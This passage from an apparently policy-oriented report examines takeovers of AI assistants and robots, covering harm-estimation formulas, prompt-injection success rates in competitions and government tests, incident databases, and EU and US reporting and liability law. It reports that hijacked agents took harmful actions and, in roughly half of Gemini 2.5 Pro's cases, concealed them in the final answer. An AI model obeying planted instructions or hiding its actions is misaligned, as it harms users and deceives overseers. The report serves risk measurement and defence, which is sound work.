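In the Romo case, the important AI was the assistant Azdoufal used, which *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* identifies as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Lichtenberg argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. This is plausible, but Azdoufal is a software engineer, so his experience is little evidence of what a beginner could do. The assistant also did not create the flaw, since DJI's servers would have accepted the same token from someone who had worked everything out by hand.

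The Shanghai demonstration is the only one of these cases in which the attacker seems to have gained access through the robot's own AI. DARKNAVY reportedly took over the first humanoid by speaking to the AI agent that handles its voice commands. A robot that obeys speech needs a way to tell whose commands to follow, because it can also hear visitors, a television or someone at an open window. Recognising the owner's voice would help, although an attacker might imitate or record it. As with spending caps for payment agents, limits on a robot's force and speed would be safer in separate software that no spoken command can change.

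## How the harm can be measured

Intruders may have entered as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts in 2026. The known attacks on Ecovacs vacuums affected only three homes, but they let strangers see inside through a camera and speak to the people there. A provider needs a common measure of harm to compare such cases, or to choose between better filters and faster detection.

The harm from a takeover can be estimated as the harm users can expect while an intruder has control, minus the harm they could expect from the same system in normal operation over the same period. The subtraction is necessary because assistants also do harm when nobody has interfered with them. For example, some users of Sabour's neutral assistant switched to a harmful option.

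For one system over one year, a rough formula is:

extra harm = P × (N × T × S + R)

P is the chance of a takeover during the year, N is the number of users the intruder reaches per day, and T is the exposure window in days. S is the average extra harm to each of those users, and R is the harm that continues after the provider restores control. If the same people come back every day, N should count only new users.

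Suppose a shopping assistant has a 2% chance of a takeover each year. The intruder would reach 1,000 new users a day for 10 days and cost each of them £5. Stolen card details would later cost users another £10,000 in total. The expected extra harm is 2% of £60,000, or £1,200 a year. Halving the exposure window to five days would reduce this to £700 if the later losses stayed the same. Halving the chance of a takeover would reduce it to £600, because the expected later losses would also halve.

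The parts of the formula affect one another. An intruder who does something conspicuous to thousands of users will probably lose control within hours, as happened with Grok, while a quiet one may do less to each user but last for months. Multiplying average reach by average window would therefore give the wrong answer, so a provider should estimate conspicuous and quiet takeovers separately and add the results. Financial loss, privacy loss and distress have no natural common unit, so separate totals are easier to defend than a single total based on invented prices.

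| Part | What people measure now | What is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | How often test attacks succeed | How many attackers try, and against which systems |
| Users reached per day | Totals in some breach notices | Daily counts |
| Exposure window | Dates in notices and public code records | The date of the first misuse |
| Severity per user | Experiments with small sums, and expert ratings like those in the Gemini study | The losses of real victims |
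| Continuing harm | Whether hostile changes persist in tests | Follow-up of victims |

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the published numbers are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks in a test that make the system do what the attacker wants. They help to estimate the chance of a takeover, but that chance also depends on how often the system is attacked.

The rate also depends heavily on which attempts the testers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the public competition that NIST summarised, hosted by the security company Gray Swan. Only 0.5% of the attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, succeeded, but competitors found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. When the researchers later reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on some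 model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

All four figures can be correct. The lowest includes beginners' failed attempts, while the highest counts the kinds of task in which somebody could find a weakness. A developer that publishes only one figure can make the same model look very safe or rather fragile.

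### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, which supports Willison's low opinion of filters that stop 99% of attacks.

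Attempts to attack an AI assistant are often not independent, meaning that the result of one attempt helps predict the result of the next. Suppose an attack always works on one assistant in 100, because of how its owner set it up, and never works on the others. The success rate across all of them is 1%. An attacker who picks one assistant at random and tries 100 times also has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack doesn't help if that assistant is immune.

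Test results fall between these extremes. The Decoder reports that Gray Swan's strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Given the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt, the formula predicts 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, and the model kept resisting in the hard ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar gap in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts near certainty.

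An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may succeed more often than the first. When red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, designed new attacks for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI was testing, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

Persistent attacks can change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models, first with single prompts and then with attackers who adapted over a conversation. The attackers' success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did comparatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate, about 8%, against persistent attackers. The attackers talked to the models directly, so the tests are closer to jailbreaking than to an attack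 through an email planted by a stranger.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of successful attacks may also contain one attack repeated many times. Testers who counted each copy as separate evidence would be too confident in their results. Zorz also reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

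The expected number of successful attacks is k × p, where k is the number of attempts and p is their average success rate, even if the attempts are not independent. A provider needs this number when each success harms one user, as with a hostile calendar invitation. When a single success is enough to reach every user, for example by exposing the password to a shared system prompt, the chance of at least one success matters more, and this does depend on how the attempts are related.

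### Results from competitions and government tests

Competitors in the Gray Swan event succeeded in 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools such as shopping or home automation services were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for those operating a screen and 2.5% for those writing code. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so the competitors showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to exploit.

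An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. The headline success rates therefore understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer concealed the action in roughly half of those cases. Concealment can leave users exposed for longer, because users who notice a theft still lose money but can stop further thefts.

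Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the success rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a stronger attacker could succeed more often. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find injection attacks. In a replica of the competition, it succeeded on 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded on only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but others may build something similar.

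CAISI has moved from public tests to a private one, HijackEval, in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on a set of practice scenarios to find the most effective one for each model, task and route of entry. It then measured the success of those attacks on new scenarios, so that an attack could not score well by luck. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

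CAISI also used an automated system to design attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other downloadable models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route of entry, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other downloadable models. The closed models also had their developers' extra safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none, to match how people would normally run it themselves. The comparison is fair for users choosing a product, but it does not separate the robustness of the models from the effect of the safeguards.

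### What developers report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier quotes the card for Claude Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). On a Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%. The test used 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

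A benchmark consisting mainly of attacks that had beaten weak models would understate a strong model's vulnerability. In the competition, none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, whereas attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time.

Opus 5 did better still as a browser agent. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic's safeguards were added. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible solution. However, if the scenarios were random trials, zero successes in 129 would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers could also succeed more often because they choose their attacks instead of drawing them at random.

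Results vary even more between tasks performed by the same model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that relied only on the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of hijacking for an assistant that operates websites for its customers.

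Other developers have published less. When VentureBeat compared safety documents in 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one injection score, for known attacks arriving through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since released more results, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, in which the hostile text is in material the model reads.

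That result and the 20.0% in Anthropic's card may describe a similar degree of safety, although the first sounds far better. If a model resists 97% of single attempts, the formula gives an attacker a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, and dependence between the attempts could lower this to 20%. Readers can compare such figures only if developers state the number of attempts.

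Anyone reading a score also needs to know which kind of injection it covers. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, an article in a minor outlet, reports that OpenAI scores its newer GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The lower figure is more relevant to someone whose assistant reads strangers' emails.

### Consequences as well as success

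An attack success rate counts every success equally, however much harm it does. The five tasks in CAISI's 2025 tests ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Suppose a trivial attack works 80% of the time and costs the user £1, while a serious one works 5% of the time and costs £1,000. The average success rate is 42.5%, but the serious attack causes over 98% of the expected loss. A defence that stopped only the trivial attack would cut the average success rate to 2.5% but reduce the expected loss by less than 2%.

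*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scores more than success. It tests 14 combinations of six models and three agent programs, including OpenClaw, on 128 simulated cases. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a hostile instruction in something the agent has to read. The cases cover the agent's whole lifecycle, including initial setup, installation of add-ons, memory, payments and recovery from an earlier attack.

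Each combination went through every case three times. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, then decided whether the agent had finished the user's task, whether the attack had succeeded, whether hostile influence remained in the agent's memory or settings, and whether the agent had pointed out a specific risk.

Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, yet the agents completed 75.0% to 97.6% of the users' tasks. On OpenClaw, 59% of runs were useful to the user but unsafe, so checking only whether the task was done would often have missed the attack. The agents' own warnings were not enough either. GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attacks still succeeded in 54.7%.

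No public attack hijacked this same model in CAISI's test. Bai and colleagues used different attacks, spread over three messages from the user, and many of these attacks targeted settings that CAISI did not test. The success rate also depended heavily on the program around the model. When GLM-5.2 ran on a program called Nanobot, attacks succeeded only 12.6% of the time. A provider therefore has to test the product it deploys and cannot rely on a rating of the underlying model.

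The score for lasting influence helps measure continuing harm, the part of the formula that attack success misses. For GLM-5.2 on Nanobot, hostile influence remained after 18.8% of runs, more than the share in which the attack achieved its aim. In at least 6% of runs, the immediate attack failed but hostile influence remained. The judge agreed with human reviewers on lasting influence only 84.3% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

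*HarnessRisk* still has no scale of severity, so a leaked password and an altered preference each count as one success. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, focuses on serious outcomes such as data theft and ransomware, but these are categories, not amounts lost. Tests on working systems can come closer to measuring loss. In one test, reported by Help Net Security, OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red cut the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order, and the shop could calculate what it lost from each.

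These tests are hard to compare. Baek and colleagues reviewed 11 security benchmarks and found that they define success differently and often don't capture everything that happened while an agent was working.

### What earlier detection would have saved

In the Instagram case, a single breach notice is enough to estimate how many people earlier detection would have protected. Meta's filing lists 20,225 people over a 44-day window, an average of about 460 accounts a day. At a constant rate, detection after seven days would have limited the number of victims to about 3,200, some 17,000 fewer.

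The rate of break-ins probably rose in the last days, as instructions spreading on Telegram let more people use the flaw. If the number of break-ins had doubled every week, about 260 would have happened in the first seven days and about half of the total in the last seven. Detection on day seven would then have prevented nearly all of them. Detection on day 37, a week before Meta found the flaw, would have prevented around 10,000, compared with about 3,200 at a constant rate.

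The doubling is only an illustration, since Meta has not published daily figures. Thieves may also have used the flaw before 17 April, which would lower the daily average. Those who knew of it early could have taken the most valuable usernames first, so the harm may have been less concentrated at the end than the thefts were.

Meta's total is an upper bound on break-ins because some of the resets may have been genuine. A stricter estimate would exclude those resets. To isolate the extra harm, it would also subtract the accounts that thieves would have stolen by other means during those weeks. It would add any owners who were locked out without a break-in.

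The filing contains almost nothing about severity. A victim who regained access after ten minutes counts the same as one who lost a username they had held for years. Meta could improve the estimate by publishing how long owners were locked out and how many never recovered their usernames.

### Incident records

The three best-known public databases are hard to use for estimating how often takeovers happen because they count different things. The OECD's monitor collects news reports and separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly do so. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit reports, also counts alleged near-harm as an incident and uses "issue" for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. MITRE ATLAS, run by an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attack methods to help defenders plan, and its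 case studies include both real attacks and researchers' exercises.

The Amazon Q release reached users' computers but is not known to have deleted anything, so it would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and could be an incident under the AI Incident Database's. Combining the databases would mix cases of injured users with near misses and demonstrations.

Even within one database, the line between categories can be unclear. OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* labels the flaw an incident, although the entry names no victim. The AI-generated explanation for the label is that the harm is "realized as the vulnerability is confirmed and the risk is active". By that reasoning, almost any confirmed flaw in a product on sale would count as harm, so a researcher using the database would have to check each entry by hand.

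The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many people were affected. The OECD entry on the Ecovacs attacks describes one man's vacuum, although strangers took over robots in at least three homes. The whole Instagram breach could be a single entry. The monitor lists the Ecovacs case under January 2025, eight months after the attacks, so a count by year would place them in 2025 instead of 2024.

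Databases that rely on press coverage can count some attacks twice and miss others. An attack involving a famous company or a shocking sentence attracts dozens of articles, and a database may record it twice if two articles describe it differently. If an intruder quietly watches through a camera, there are no articles to record. A rising count might therefore mean more takeovers, more interest from journalists, or better software for finding news.

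Researchers sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. If one database had 100 takeovers, another had 80, and 40 were in both, the usual estimate of the true total would be 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200, of which 60 are in neither. But the method assumes that the lists are independent. Both databases rely largely on published reports, so they tend to find the same well-publicised cases. The estimate would therefore be too low, and it could not be used to work out how many takeovers nobody had noticed.

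### What a provider would have to record

A provider has much better information than the press about the harm to users, but only if it starts collecting data before an intruder takes control. It needs a record of how much harm occurs in normal operation, such as daily counts of disputed payments, complaints, lost accounts and corrected advice. Without that record, nobody can later distinguish the harm the intruder caused from the product's ordinary failures.

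To work out when users were exposed, the provider needs a time-stamped history of every change to the system prompt, weights, tools and permissions, including which account made it. It could also ask the live assistant the same test questions every day and save the answers, which is how Scarso and colleagues detected the unexplained shift in Grok's answers. Neither record would have revealed the theft of Drift's tokens, so the provider also has to log where each token is used and what data it retrieves.

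To count the people reached, the provider has to know which version of the system each user dealt with and what the agent did for them. For a hijacked agent, the provider also needs the records of tasks and text sources that Li proposes.

A before-and-after comparison is most reliable if the intruder could not reach some users, perhaps because they had an older version. Suppose disputed payments rose from 2 to 9 per 1,000 among users of the altered assistant, and from 2 to 3 per 1,000 among the others over the same weeks. One of the seven extra disputes per 1,000 would then have happened anyway, and the other six are attributed to the takeover. This works only if disputes would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, so the provider should check that they did in earlier months.

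The provider needs to keep recording harm after it repairs the system, because planted memories, copied passwords and signed contracts can go on costing users money. It could survey samples of affected and unaffected users after one, six and twelve months, asking both groups about the same kinds of loss.

The chance of a takeover is the hardest part for one company to estimate. A provider that has run an assistant for three years without a known takeover can say with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about one a year, assuming it would have noticed one. To get a useful estimate, providers would have to pool their records, including failed attempts and the number of systems in use. They may be reluctant to do so because the figures could embarrass them or help someone sue them.

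Detailed records also create a risk for users. The Drift intruders looked for passwords in old support cases, and a complete archive of conversations would be even more tempting. Counts, version numbers and coded user identifiers are enough for much of this analysis, so a provider could delete most of the conversation text after a short period. It should keep the logs where ordinary administrators cannot alter them, because an intruder with an administrator's account might otherwise erase the evidence, as the Drift intruders tried to do.

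## What the law requires when control is lost

The provider holds the records that would show how much harm a takeover did, and victims may never see them unless a law forces the provider to share them. Other laws set how well a provider must secure its system and whether it must pay when someone breaks in. The European Union has the most detailed rules on disclosure, security and liability. In the United States, most of the rules come from individual states or from older law on data breaches and negligence.

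### The duty to prevent a takeover

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming takeovers directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, on pre-trained components, and through inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention prompt injection, but a planted email that makes an assistant leak files fits the last of these categories fairly well.

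It is less clear that an employee is a "third party", or that someone who misuses valid access is exploiting a vulnerability. But a provider could hardly ignore insiders, because Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in general.

The bigger limit is the restriction to "high-risk" systems. These are systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. General chatbots and coding assistants normally fall outside this category. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with the latest amendments marked, shows that the Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

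Article 15 is also not yet binding. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only provides convenience or assists the user. The navigation of a robot vacuum would probably be excluded as a convenience.

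Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty clearly covers theft or alteration of the model's weights. It is less clear whether it covers system prompts, because the duty concerns the model, and a provider adds a system prompt to the model for a particular product.

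For most of the systems in this report, the more useful law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The Act also covers remote processing that the maker designs or is responsible for, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A vacuum's app and servers are therefore covered along with the vacuum. The Act applies whether or not customers pay.

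From 11 December 2027, makers will have to assess a product's security risks before selling it and sell it without known exploitable flaws. They must also protect its commands, programs and configuration against unauthorised changes. A system prompt is arguably a form of configuration, so this requirement could protect ordinary assistants as Article 15 protects high-risk ones. Makers must fix flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting these requirements generally counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

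The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, including by their own staff. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers. In 2023, it accused the camera maker Ring of security failures that let hackers watch and harass people in their homes, and the settlement included $5.8 million for refunds. The agency brings such cases after the harm, and companies have to infer from them what level of security it expects.

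### Reports to authorities and users

Makers' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, earlier than the rest of the Act. Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect the integrity of important "data or functions", or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product.

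According to the European Commission's summary of the *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within one month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national security incident team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

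The maker must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what they can do. The law sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If the maker does not inform users in time, the national team may inform them itself. It can also order the maker to inform the public when that would help to contain an incident.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline for telling authorities | Notice to users |
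|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaw or severe incident in a product | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes, to affected users |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Yes, if the risk is high |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | None required |
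| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the largest models | Without undue delay | None required |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | None required |

These duties also apply to products already on the EU market before December 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields. They continue after a maker stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), which relies on guidance the Commission published in July. This matters for owners of cheap connected devices, who may keep using them long after the maker has moved on to newer models. Makers don't have to search their old products for past attacks, but they cannot ignore news of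 a current one, since a customer's complaint or a press report can start the 24-hour reporting period.

The AI Act sets a much higher threshold for reporting. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules start. For the largest models, a voluntary EU code of practice adds some detail. Companies that follow it report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

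California sets an even higher threshold for incidents involving model weights. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumptive threshold. If an intruder altered such a model so that it recommended a worthless investment, and a million people lost $50 each, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was physically hurt. If the altered model gave one person medical advice that injured them, the developer would have to report the incident, provided it could connect the injury to the intrusion.

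Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but only one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely but kept a shorter deadline.

The triggers are this narrow because lawmakers wrote both state laws with disasters in mind, and a low threshold would burden a small office with reports of minor intrusions. But injury is a poor test for whether someone has tampered with a model. It often appears long after the tampering, when a report is too late to protect other users, and people may never connect the two.

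The oldest and best-established duty to inform users is the duty to notify them of data breaches. In the EU, a personal-data breach includes unauthorised access to personal data as well as its loss or alteration. All 50 American states also have breach laws, but they usually cover only the kinds of information they list, such as financial details, identity numbers or a username with its password.

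### Compensation after an attack

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text said "after" 9 December, and a correction moved the start from 10 December to 9 December. The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them a kind of damage the law covers.

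Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem*, an article on Germany's draft version, lists safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements among the factors that courts must consider. Weak security can therefore make software defective even if it does everything its owner asks. A humanoid robot that obeys any stranger within radio range would likely be defective for this reason. But this factor covers only safety-relevant requirements, so a flaw that exposes nothing but old messages may be a serious security failure without making the product unsafe in the Directive's sense.

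The Directive limits companies' ability to defend against such claims by blaming the intruder, as they often do. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. The Directive's recitals give the example of an attacker exploiting a security flaw. The rule exists because victims can rarely find the attacker, let alone collect money from them, whereas the maker could have fixed the flaw. It doesn't make companies liable for every successful attack, because a court might find that a product wasn't defective if an exceptionally skilled intruder got past reasonable defences.

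Makers remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale from things they control, including their updates and any failure to supply necessary security updates. An assistant's provider can change it every day, so the date someone first downloaded it should matter little in judging whether it was safe when the harm occurred. A user's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, for example if they ignored an update that would have prevented the harm.

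The law covers a much narrower range of harm than a takeover can cause. The losses covered include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage. Property damage of any amount now counts, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The law also covers the destruction or corruption of private data, but not of files that someone uses for work, even if they also use them privately.

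Stolen money, lost accounts and invaded privacy do not by themselves qualify as covered losses under the Directive. Bad advice usually does not qualify either. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of faulty career guidance from a language model, for which the maker would owe nothing under these rules. Medical advice that injures someone is a harder case, because the injury is a covered loss but the Directive does not treat information as a product. A court would have to decide whether an altered assistant was defective software or had merely passed on bad information.

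Victims may still have other claims. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves intact national claims based on contract, warranty or fault. EU data protection law also entitles people to compensation for distress and other non-financial harm caused by unlawful handling of their data. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that fear of future misuse after a hack can count as such harm, although the person has to prove it.

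These rights depend on national laws that many countries have been slow to write. Reed Smith found that, with fewer than four months until the deadline, three of the 27 member states had finished their laws. Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish, publishing its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a consumer generally cannot sue a private company under the Directive alone.

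Germany's law also helps victims get evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and will presume the product defective if the company refuses. The court can also demand records from outside suppliers. A person harmed by a hijacked assistant would struggle to prove what happened without the provider's logs, so access to records may help them as much as the wider definition of a product. Reed Smith warns that national versions of the law differ, including on when courts may presume a defect and on compensation for pain and suffering.

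American victims depend mainly on state law, which varies and has not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Many states restrict product-liability claims for purely financial loss. A company can also argue that the intruder's crime broke the causal link between the company's mistake and the harm, although this usually fails if the crime was foreseeable. Contract claims can also be hard to win, as the dismissal of the Facebook account holders' claims in January 2026 shows.

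### The four cases under present law

Suppose the same events happened today and affected people in the EU. For questions of compensation, suppose also that the victims were using products covered by the new liability law.

| Case | Report to authorities | Notice to users | Losses the new liability law might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2026 | Required | Required | Lost private photos, diagnosed psychological harm |
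| Grok, May 2025 | Arguable | Arguable | Few, if any |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Required | Required | None known, because the deletion failed |
| Ecovacs, 2024 | Required | Required | Diagnosed psychological harm, injury or damage in the home |

Meta would face two overlapping duties over the stolen Instagram accounts. Strangers could read private messages, which is a personal data breach that puts the owners at obvious risk. The app is also a software product. If the recovery tool on Meta's servers is part of what makes the app work, the faulty check was an actively exploited vulnerability, and Meta would have had to send its first warning by the day after it found the flaw. Meta would also have to notify the owners without undue delay. It took nearly three weeks to notify users formally, which might be hard to justify.

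Compensation would be much less certain. A stolen username can be worth a lot of money, but its loss is neither an injury nor damage to property. If an intruder had deleted an owner's only copies of family photos, the owner would have a better claim.

The Amazon Q release fits the Cyber Resilience Act most clearly because someone had put malicious code into a product, which counts as a severe incident even though the code failed to delete anything. AWS knew of the problem by 23:21 UTC on 18 July 2025 at the latest. Under today's rules, it would have had to send the authorities an early warning by the same time on 19 July and a fuller notification by the same time on 21 July. AWS did not publish its notice until 24 July UTC. The law sets no exact deadline for telling users, but AWS would have found it harder to delay once the authorities knew and could warn users themselves.

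If the code had worked, many of the victims would have been programmers who lost files they used for work. The Directive would not have covered those files, although it could cover a hobbyist's private project.

Ecovacs would have to report that attackers were exploiting its robots, and tell owners about the flaw and any steps they could take. An email that only advised owners to change their passwords would probably not be enough if the company knew the camera's PIN check didn't work. The security rules that start in December 2027 would also bar the company from putting a robot on the market with a PIN flaw that researchers had already shown in public.

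A family woken by a stranger shouting through their vacuum could claim compensation under the Directive for a diagnosed psychological injury, but not for fright alone. The company might argue that the owner was at fault for reusing a password, and a court that agreed could reduce the award. The broken PIN check would weaken that argument, because the PIN was meant to protect the camera even from someone who had the password.

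The known Ecovacs victims lived in the United States, where they would have much weaker rights to be notified. State breach laws cover listed kinds of data, which don't usually include a stranger's view of a living room. An owner might therefore get a letter when a shop leaks a password but not when someone has watched the family through a camera.

Grok is the least certain case. No personal data is known to have leaked in the May 2025 incident, and Article 15 would not apply to a general chatbot. Article 55 probably applies to xAI's largest models, but the incident was an edit to a system prompt, which left the model itself unchanged. SB 53 would not require a report either, because nobody touched the weights and nobody is known to have been injured.

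The best argument for requiring xAI to notify users comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. Someone altered the text that controlled the chatbot's answers without going through the approved process, which affected the integrity of one of its functions. If answering questions truthfully is an "important" function of a chatbot, the edit was a severe incident and xAI would have to inform affected users. xAI could reply that the law protects a product's security features and the data they guard, not the quality of its answers. No court is known to have decided this.

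### Data leaks and altered behaviour

The law appears to give people a right to know when their data leaks, but often not when someone has altered their AI assistant. This is clear in the United States, where every state requires notice when certain personal data is breached, but the frontier-model laws in California and New York require reports to officials but not notice to users. The EU's AI Act has the same gap because its incident reports also go to authorities.

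European data law incidentally covers some changes to an AI system's behaviour, because they also alter personal data. For example, an intruder might plant a false preference in an assistant's stored memories about a person, which could lead that person to make a bad purchase. Those memories are personal data, so altering them could be a reportable breach. A rewritten system prompt could lead to the same purchase, but data law would normally not cover it because the prompt contains nothing about the person.

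The Cyber Resilience Act has narrowed the gap further since September 2026. Its wording on the integrity of functions could cover a changed prompt, and its wording on malicious code covers many hijacked updates. But the Act applies only to products on the market. McKinsey built Lilli for its own staff, so the Act would probably not apply if an intruder rewrote Lilli's prompts, even if clients later relied on the resulting reports.

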